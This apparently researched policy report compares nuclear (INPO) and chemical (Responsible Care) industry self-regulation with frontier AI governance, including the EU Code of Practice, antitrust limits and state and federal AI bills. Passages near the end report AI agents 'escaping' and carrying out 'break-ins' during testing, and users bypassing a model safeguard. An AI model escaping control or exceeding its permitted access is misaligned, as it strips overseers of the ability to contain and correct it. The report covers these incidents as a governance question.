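INPO found the problem more than a year before the NRC acted, but could not make the company fix it. INPO's criticism carried much more weight after the NRC closed the plant. A self-regulator can therefore be good at finding a careless member and still need somebody else who can stop that member from operating.

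### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, partly because they broke down less often. Camacho cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Safety also saved money. INPO executive Jeff Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

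It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also demanded better control rooms and training. Owners closed some of the weaker plants, and in the 1990s many began selling power at market prices, which made reliability more valuable. Place himself, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), gave the utilities' own teams most of the credit. The question is harder to settle because every American operator belongs to INPO, which leaves no non-members for comparison.

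Camacho writes that the country has not had a nuclear accident since, but in 2002 workers at Ohio's Davis-Besse plant, whose owner was an INPO member, discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's lid.

Membership may not stay universal as new companies enter the industry. Of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026, according to Camacho. Oklo hoped to join. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Most of these companies are still years from generating electricity, so insurers may still persuade them to join. But the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture, and that would leave less regulatory oversight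 to back up INPO's warnings.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to protect its own reputation. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted the Responsible Care programme and made it a condition of membership. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government distrust.

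The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. These covered matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but set no targets for results. The pollution code required a company to keep reducing its waste but let it choose how much and how, so it could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the result, signed by its chief executive.

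The association could revoke the membership of a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. One of its directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

### What King and Lenox measured

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the chemical industry could regulate itself without sanctions. They used the reports of toxic emissions that large American plants have had to file with the government since 1987. The data covered 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program, in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the plants.

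Adding up pounds of pollution would treat arsenic and rubbing alcohol alike, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity:

plant's emissions = sum over chemicals of (pounds released ÷ the chemical's reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency rules. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and compared the prediction with its actual emissions. A company counted as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to these predictions from one year to the next.

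Companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, as were large companies, those with well-known names and those in dirtier lines of business. King and Lenox had expected the heavier polluters to join, since a company with a poor record gains most from looking like everyone else. Membership can also act as informal insurance, because a company that has an accident can say that it followed accepted practice.

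In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter test, which allowed for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect, but it relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safer conclusion is that the programme did not speed up members' improvement, and King and Lenox are cautious about claiming that the programme slowed it.

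The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. One explanation King and Lenox offer is that Responsible Care drew critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme may have helped by putting pressure on non-members, though this is a guess.

The measure has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. The codes also cover more than toxic releases, and the statistical models explained little of the variation between companies.

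King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, and that informed outsiders may need to administer them. They contrasted the chemical industry's programme with INPO, which had fewer companies, less competition between them and, in Rees's phrase, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown its assessments to the NRC, while the chemical association had no comparable partner to report a member to.

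### Later studies and outside certification

Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade associations' programmes suggests that a credible threat of expulsion deters the worst polluters from joining, while programmes without one tend to attract them. A programme that admits careless companies and takes no action against them therefore lets them benefit from its reputation. The Frontier Model Forum's strict admission rules avoid this danger.

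Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Companies choose whether to join the programme, so members may differ from non-members in ways that also affect pollution. To account for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used outside influences on a company's decision to join, which imitates an experiment. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

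The same two economists found the opposite for accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which estimated that membership cut accidents by about 69%, or roughly three a year for every 100 plants. The two results are compatible because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and stops production, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. Advice from other companies may be enough when a firm already wants the result, as nuclear operators wanted fewer shutdowns, but may fail when most of the benefit goes to others.

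Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find voluntary pollution programmes quite effective, while others find them useless or counterproductive. The evidence on Responsible Care's effect on emissions is mostly unfavourable.

By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a management system and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 it required independent certification of every member. A federal report credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving the programme, King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. Certification fills the gap in inspection, but it examines how a company manages safety more than how much it emits. The association must still decide what happens to a member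 that fails certification.

### Where AI stands

The table compares frontier AI in December 2026 with the two older cases. The chemical column describes the programme's first decade, which King and Lenox studied.

| Condition | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 22 members | About 1,500 firms, 130 to 160 of them members | About a dozen that could train a leading model |
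| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Partial |
| New firms | Almost none until recently | Many | Four of the ten strongest developers are recent |
| Foreign competitors | None | Many | Chinese developers about half a year behind |
| Inspection | Staff from other plants | Self-assessment | Outside auditors due by 31 December |
| Sanctions | Grades, dearer insurance, reports to the regulator | Expulsion, never used | None in the White House Accord |
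| Regulator in reserve | NRC can shut a plant | Government enforced pollution law, but not the codes | No federal licensing agency, though Washington has intervened |

AI clearly meets the condition of having few developers, which makes it easier to notice who has not joined. It partly meets the conditions on reputation, inspection and a regulator. Free entry, foreign rivals and the lack of sanctions count against self-regulation in AI.

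AI companies share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would turn the public against all of them. But they also compete on safety for recruits and customers, whereas households served by nuclear utilities could rarely choose their electricity company. King and Lenox warn that bodies set up to protect an industry's reputation can work on public perception without reducing the underlying danger.

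The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor, and the government does not license auditors, according to the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Cato welcomes this flexibility, but it lets a developer pick a lenient auditor. Anthropic's embedded evaluators come closer to INPO's inspection visits. David Victor, a professor on INPO's advisory board, writes in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) that these evaluators lack the necessary independence. He also doubts that AI companies would lend staff to inspect rivals, as utilities do, because they fear losing key people and trade secrets. He proposes instead a well-paid permanent staff of engineers who worry about AI safety.

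Cato notes that because the Accord's promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company for breaking them. That would give the Accord a penalty that its text lacks, but nobody has tried it. A company can also avoid this risk by promising nothing, so the penalty would fall only on members.

Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, but an episode in June 2026 suggests it can still intervene quickly. After reports that users could bypass a safeguard, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026). The NRC's threat of a shutdown is different because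 a nuclear operator knows which conduct will lead to one and can avoid it. An unpredictable directive gives a careless developer much less reason to change.

### The proposed standards authority

In July Demis Hassabis proposed a body that would test frontier models before release. He modelled it on the industry-funded authority that oversees American brokers, and wanted it to have government backing and a board with a majority of independent experts, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. In September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

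Plans for the body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, include rules for reporting incidents and a system for accrediting auditors. The founders had not settled who could join, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic push to set up an AI safety body* (Li, 2026), a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. Meta and many open-weight developers were not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Taha reports in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel".

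A body of this kind would have better inspection than Responsible Care had in the 1990s, but without a regulator to receive its findings, it would resemble INPO at Peach Bottom before the NRC stepped in. It would also start with a smaller share of the industry. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, whereas each AI agreement has attracted a different group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a declaration on testing and shutting down dangerous systems, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

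### Are utilities a fair comparison?

One objection to the nuclear model is that coordination was easy for a few American utilities with no foreign rivals. In 1979 most of them were local monopolies whose regulators let them recover reasonable costs from customers, so a utility that spent more on safety did not lose customers to one that spent less. No newcomer could build a reactor without years of licensing. An AI developer that slows down can lose users within weeks, possibly to a company in another country.

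Other industries have also found INPO hard to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Bob Graham, who co-chaired the presidential commission on the disaster, urged oil companies to follow the nuclear and chemical industries' example (NEI Nuclear Notes, 2011). His co-chair, Bill Reilly, insisted that any new body should supplement strong federal regulation. In 2015 James Ellis, who had run INPO, gave a talk called *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, with a subtitle about why the system works and why it can't be replicated (Ellis, 2015).

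Some evidence supports comparing AI with nuclear power. INPO kept its members after many American reactors began competing to sell electricity, so it did not depend entirely on its members having monopolies. Operators also extended peer review across borders after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster by forming a global association, which Victor says now helps review nearly every reactor in the world. He accepts that strong competition leaves any AI scheme vulnerable to companies that refuse to join, and recommends starting with the big developers working in the United States and then expanding.

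These replies are convincing for safety practices, which a developer can adopt without falling behind its competitors. Foreign reactor operators likewise joined the global association because sharing lessons about accidents had few drawbacks for them and they were not competing for the same customers.

The comparison with nuclear power is much weaker for coordination to slow AI development. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) never asked its members to produce less electricity, and its safety work helped them produce more. Slowing AI development is closer to cutting pollution in the chemical industry, where the company paid for the cuts and others received most of the benefit.

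## Who signed the EU Code of Practice and who did not

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, like Responsible Care and the White House Accord, but it has a law and a regulator behind it. A company that signs already has a legal duty to do much of what it promises, and since August 2026 the regulator has been able to fine companies that neglect that duty.

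### The Code and the AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, took effect on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have longer to comply. The rules cover any developer that puts such a model on the European market, including one that gives it away.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code came out on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters describe how any developer of a general-purpose model can meet its duties under Article 53 of the AI Act. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with "systemic risk", who have further duties under Article 55.

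The EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it is very capable or has a large effect on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export rules. Developers of these models must address risks that include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

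| Duty under the Act | Chapter of the Code | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Transparency | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Transparency | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
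| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Safety and security | No | No | Yes |

The open-source exemption is narrow. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), it covers some documentation under certain conditions and never applies to a model with systemic risk. It gives real relief to a small laboratory with a modest open model, but Z.ai would get none for GLM-5.3 if the Commission classified that model as having systemic risk. The model's hacking capabilities make a strong case for doing so. Article 55's requirement that developers secure their models fits open weights badly, because anyone can download the weights without stealing them.

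### The signatories

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs from Europe. The others are AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

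The list of signatories has become shorter since 1 August 2025, when Kroet (2025) reported 26. The large companies on that first list remain, so the firms that left were small, and some of them may have had no general-purpose model.

Meta has not signed any part of the EU Code of Practice, and neither has any Chinese developer, including Z.ai and MiniMax, which both signed the Seoul commitments. Nvidia, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and Reflection AI have not signed either. About a dozen firms could plausibly train a leading model within a year. Six of them, all American, have signed the code's safety chapter, and Meta is the only American firm in the group that has not.

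Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to *AI Act*, an analysis by the French law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act.

The second reason has some substance. Article 55 requires developers to test their models by attacking them, but it does not say that outsiders must do the testing. That expectation comes mainly from the Code. But in November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that wants to argue for a looser reading of the law has a reason not to sign a code that contains the stricter one.

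xAI objected mainly to the copyright rules, which it called overreach. This is an odd choice for a free-rider, since the chapter it accepted is the one that protects everybody. But xAI had already promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, so the safety chapter may have added little cost, whereas a copyright policy could limit the data it trains on.

Chinese developers probably see little to gain from signing. The main benefit is an easier relationship with a European regulator, which matters less to a company whose European users mostly download its model weights. These developers are still subject to the Act, and Arab48 reports that the Commission sent some of its first requests for information to Chinese companies.

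### What a signature changes

Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission promised to focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, which makes the Commission's demands more predictable and reduces paperwork. Signatories also sit on a task force chaired by the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, which gives them regular contact with the people who would investigate them.

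Developers can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until there is a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the EU has officially recognised, but the AI Office can decide that the demonstration fails. Under Article 53, a developer gets a legal presumption of compliance only by following a harmonised standard, so UGGC Avocats goes too far in describing the benefit of signing as a presumption of compliance.

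A company that does not sign the code has the same duties and must prove that it meets them by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". It has to write its own account of how it meets each duty and persuade the AI Office that the account is good enough. xAI must do this for transparency and copyright, and Meta for all the duties the code covers. According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission has said that non-signatories will face stricter checks.

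A company that refuses to sign may still be held to the Code's standards. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. He is a lawyer who represents developers before the regulator, so he has seen the requests. If he is right, Meta's refusal preserved an argument about what the law requires but spared it few obligations.

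### The power that lapsed

The original Article 56, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act (a binding measure that carries out an existing law) and "give it a general validity within the Union". There is no sign that the Commission did so for this Code. The Commission and a board of national representatives confirmed that the Code was adequate, but the Commission left it voluntary.

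The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act, removed that option in July 2026. It replaced the paragraph that provided for it with one that requires the Commission to assess whether codes are adequate and publish the result, but does not mention general validity.

The loss may matter less than it seems, because the Act did not say that general validity would make a code compulsory, and Article 53 would presumably still have let a company comply in other ways.

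The Omnibus did not change the Commission's separate power under Article 56 to write common rules for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. Those rules would apply to every developer, but the Commission would first have to reverse its own finding that the Code is adequate. The possibility of such rules gives signatories a reason to keep the Code credible, much as fear of the NRC gave nuclear operators a reason to support INPO. Meta also benefits from the signatories' efforts, because as long as the Code works, the Commission does not have to write binding rules that Meta might like even less.

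### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order changes and restrict a model's availability in the EU. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

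The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover below €500 million can lose a larger share of its income. A start-up with sales of €100 million could be fined 15% of them. For a large developer, paying 3% may be cheaper than complying. If a safety measure cost 5% to 7% of revenue every year, as Anthropic's defences against distillation might, a single 3% fine would not be enough to make a company adopt it, even if the company were certain to be caught. Losing access to European customers would be a much bigger threat, though a weaker one for a developer whose weights are already public.

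Mätzler dates the first letters to 24 August. Mondaq gives the 29th, but the press had reported them by the 26th. One set went to leading developers and covered security against theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that the safety questions did not go to every developer because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. The copyright letters went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

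The Commission named no recipients until October, when it confirmed that it had written to OpenAI and Anthropic (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered about their models' summer break-ins were insufficient. On 6 November it asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press.

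Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information.

| Developer | What it signed | Action under the AI Act known by early December 2026 |
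|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | All three chapters | Two rounds of questions; formal probes reportedly planned |
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft | All three chapters | None made public |
| xAI | Safety and security | None made public |
| Meta | Nothing | None made public |
| Chinese developers | Nothing | Requests to some, not named |

So far, enforcement seems to depend more on known accidents than on whether a company signed the Code, and the promised difference in treatment is hard to find. Some signatories may have avoided the first safety letter because they were in close contact with the Commission, which would be a small benefit. But the only companies that appear to be heading for formal investigation signed the whole Code. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models, and any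 questions the Commission has put to Meta remain private.

The cases could also fail. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment. If the companies win, the Code cannot fill that gap, because the Commission fines developers for breaking the Act, not the Code.

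### What signatories and holdouts publish

Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing systemic risk and a report on each model, and sends both to the AI Office through a confidential platform. Outsiders therefore cannot easily compare what signatories and non-signatories do, because they have to rely on what each company chooses to publish.

Anthropic, which signed the Code, publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, reports on its models' risks, and long accounts of its tests. Meta, which declined to sign, published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. The first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control, which the Code covers. Anthropic does better on this comparison, but its policy dates from 2023 and Meta's framework appeared five months before the Code, so neither company started publishing because of the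 Code.

Mistral also signed all three chapters, although it ranked last in the Future of Life Institute's index. However, the index rates many things the Code does not cover, and Mistral may have given the AI Office information that it has not published.

Training data summaries are public, and by August 2026 many developers had published only vague ones or none, according to Euractiv. More than 30 companies received letters, which shows how widespread the problem was.

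### Has the Code reduced free-riding?

Most of the strong developers that signed had already accepted similar duties. Five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the whole Code, but Meta, the sixth, did not. The Act imposes most of the burden whether or not a company signs, so simpler paperwork is enough to attract one that already meant to comply. xAI is the best counterexample, since it never joined the Forum but accepted the Code's safety chapter.

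The year before enforcement began is better evidence about the law itself. From August 2025 the duties applied to new models, but the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them. At the end of that year, more than 30 companies had failed to publish a training summary or to answer informal questions about copyright, which are among the Act's least demanding requirements. Without penalties, the legal duties evidently left plenty of room for free-riding. Virkkunen says the large developers that received the safety letters have replied, but it is not yet known whether the letters changed any company's behavior.

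The signatories of an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, say that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

So far, the Code mainly shows that firms will sign what the law already requires. The Act could do more to reduce free-riding because it applies to Meta and Moonshot on the same terms as Anthropic, but only in safety practices, since neither text restricts how fast a company may develop AI. Its effect also depends on whom the Commission pursues. If the Commission acts against a developer that signed nothing and reported nothing, staying outside the Code will start to look costly. If it first fines only OpenAI and Anthropic, other developers may conclude that those companies were fined because they disclosed their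 accidents.

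## Binding outsiders by law

The EU's AI Act binds Meta and Moonshot whether or not they sign the Code. The United States has no federal law like it, so American developers that want a common limit on the pace of AI development must either agree on one themselves or ask Congress to impose it. A private agreement would be risky under antitrust law, and outsiders could ignore it.

### What antitrust law forbids

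The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts take this to mean unreasonable restraints and judge agreements in two ways, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. They treat some kinds, such as price fixing and deals to restrict output, as illegal per se, regardless of any justification. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

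A promise to slow the growth of AI capabilities could count as a deal to restrict output. Holland & Knight doubts that any safety argument would justify an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production, and past cases support that view. In the 1970s an American engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until Washington, D.C., raised their fees, even though higher fees might have improved the defendants' representation.

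The legal risk of an agreement therefore depends on what the companies promise. Holland & Knight contrasts promising to slow down jointly with promising to invest in joint safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably judge the research agreement under the rule of reason, but that agreement wouldn't slow anybody down. Amodei also suggests shared checkpoints, which would require a model that reached a given level of hacking skill to pass certain tests before its developer went further. Checkpoints would carry more legal risk than joint research. Embedded evaluators carry little, because a company can admit them without consulting its rivals.

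Companies that jointly shut out a rival also risk breaking the law. In the 1930s a guild of American dress makers refused to supply shops that also sold copies of its members' designs, and in 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order to stop the boycott. AI companies could face a similar case if they jointly cut off firms they suspected of distillation, although a company acting alone can generally choose its own customers.

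Since a 1961 case about railroads that had campaigned for laws to hurt truckers, the Supreme Court has let competitors jointly ask the government for rules that reduce competition. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore lobby Congress together to slow the whole industry, although they could face lawsuits for agreeing with each other to slow down.

### Waivers and safe harbours

In his September essay, Amodei accepted that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, such as "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". A 1984 law already gives joint research ventures partial protection. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government in advance doesn't risk triple damages. But the law generally doesn't protect an agreement to limit the members' other research, which is what pacing would require.

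The government can also supervise an agreement directly. In 2020 the emergency agency FEMA used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give medical suppliers a defence against antitrust claims while they coordinated deliveries during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI would come close to the mediation that Amodei wants.

Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of antitrust action can deter laboratories from working together on safety. He suggests new laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from regulators. In 2024, US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between rivals, which has increased the need for guidance.

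An antitrust waiver for joint testing and incident reports would probably do little harm to competition. A waiver that covered the pace of AI development would need closer supervision, because companies that can lawfully slow down together might also find it easier to keep prices high. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they can form a cartel.

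Even a well-designed waiver would not bind outsiders. In the three-firm example, C gained by staying out of an agreement between A and B, and it would gain just as much if the government had permitted that agreement.

### How other industries made their rules binding

The simplest way to bind everyone is to copy industry practice into a statute. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, and American states write it into law. Electricians in those states have to follow the code whether or not they have any connection to the association.

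A 1938 law let securities dealers form an association under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Members could give one another discounts that they withheld from outsiders, which persuaded many firms to join. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every dealer that does business with the public. The association's successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), writes rules for its members, inspects them and penalizes violations, but the SEC approves the rules and can overturn the penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

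The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for decades before they became law. On 14 August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. Congress passed a law in 2005 to make such standards enforceable, and the first 83 became mandatory in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The industry still drafts the standards, and a federal regulator approves them or sends them back.

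Some European governments extend private agreements to firms that never signed them. About a tenth of French employees belong to a union, yet collective agreements cover more than nine in ten, largely because the labour ministry can apply an agreement to every employer in a sector. In 1933 the US Congress let trade associations write codes that the president could make binding on a whole industry. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1935 because it gave away too much of Congress's power. An American version for AI would therefore need clear limits from Congress and an agency that makes the final decision.

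| Route | Precedent | Closest AI equivalent by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy industry practice into a statute | National Electrical Code | California's SB 53 |
| Compulsory membership of a self-regulatory body | Securities dealers | Hassabis's proposed testing body, if Congress made joining compulsory |
| Make voluntary standards mandatory | Electricity after the 2003 blackout | The White House Accord, if Congress acted on it |
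| Extend an agreement to a whole sector | French collective agreements | The EU's power to give a code general validity, which lapsed in July |

The first binding rules for electricity came almost four years after the disaster, even though the industry already had standards that Congress could build on. AI companies have only begun to write standards. Regulators can also exclude a power company, which has to connect to a grid that others run, or a securities dealer, which needs a registration. A developer that publishes its weights online can reach users without anyone's permission.

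### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as the leading companies had already promised to do. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states place the main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn more than $500 million a year. In California, a developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue one must still publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. Safe Superintelligence could therefore train an extremely capable system without having to publish a safety framework, because it has no product to bring in revenue. A developer that reached the same capability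 with compute below the threshold would have even fewer duties.

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes it as similar to the other two laws, except that only SB 315 requires outside audits. A federal draft in June built on that requirement, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, so a state rule can shape a national one.

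Utah considered a bill with the same thresholds as California's, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee approved it without dissent, but the bill died in the Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the measure. None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### Amodei's five principles

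On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe them:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess its safeguards whenever it started to train a frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before release. It would also have to report serious incidents.
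- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's.
- **A limit on self-improvement.** After a large jump in capability, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to help build the next one. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
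- **Pacing.** An agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds, and a developer whose safeguards had not kept up could not train or deploy a model beyond them.

Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on compute, but he proposes no values for them, so the strength of the pacing rule would depend on the agency. He also wants federal law to be a floor that states can exceed. He wants a law so that the rules also bind developers who would not join voluntarily. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, according to an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan.

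The more each new model speeds up research, the more the 60-to-90-day wait would slow a developer. If a company trains a much better model every six months, the wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for a third to half of the time. The company's progress would fall by about 8% to 12% if each model makes research 30% faster than its predecessor did, and by 17% to 25% if each model doubles the speed. The company would lose about one to three months of progress a year, so an American lead of six or seven months would last at least two years even if Chinese companies did not slow down.

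OpenAI's position is less clear. On 9 September Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. But the memo that Altman and Brockman published on 30 November proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with each laboratory proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Diario TI notes that the memo relies on standards that companies would agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. Competitors that agreed on such limits without government involvement could face the antitrust problem that Holland & Knight describes, and outsiders would still be free to ignore the limits. The national rules that OpenAI asked for in September could solve both problems.

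### The bills in Congress

The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

| Tier, for developers that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations | Further threshold, over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on new models and serious incidents |
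| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously |

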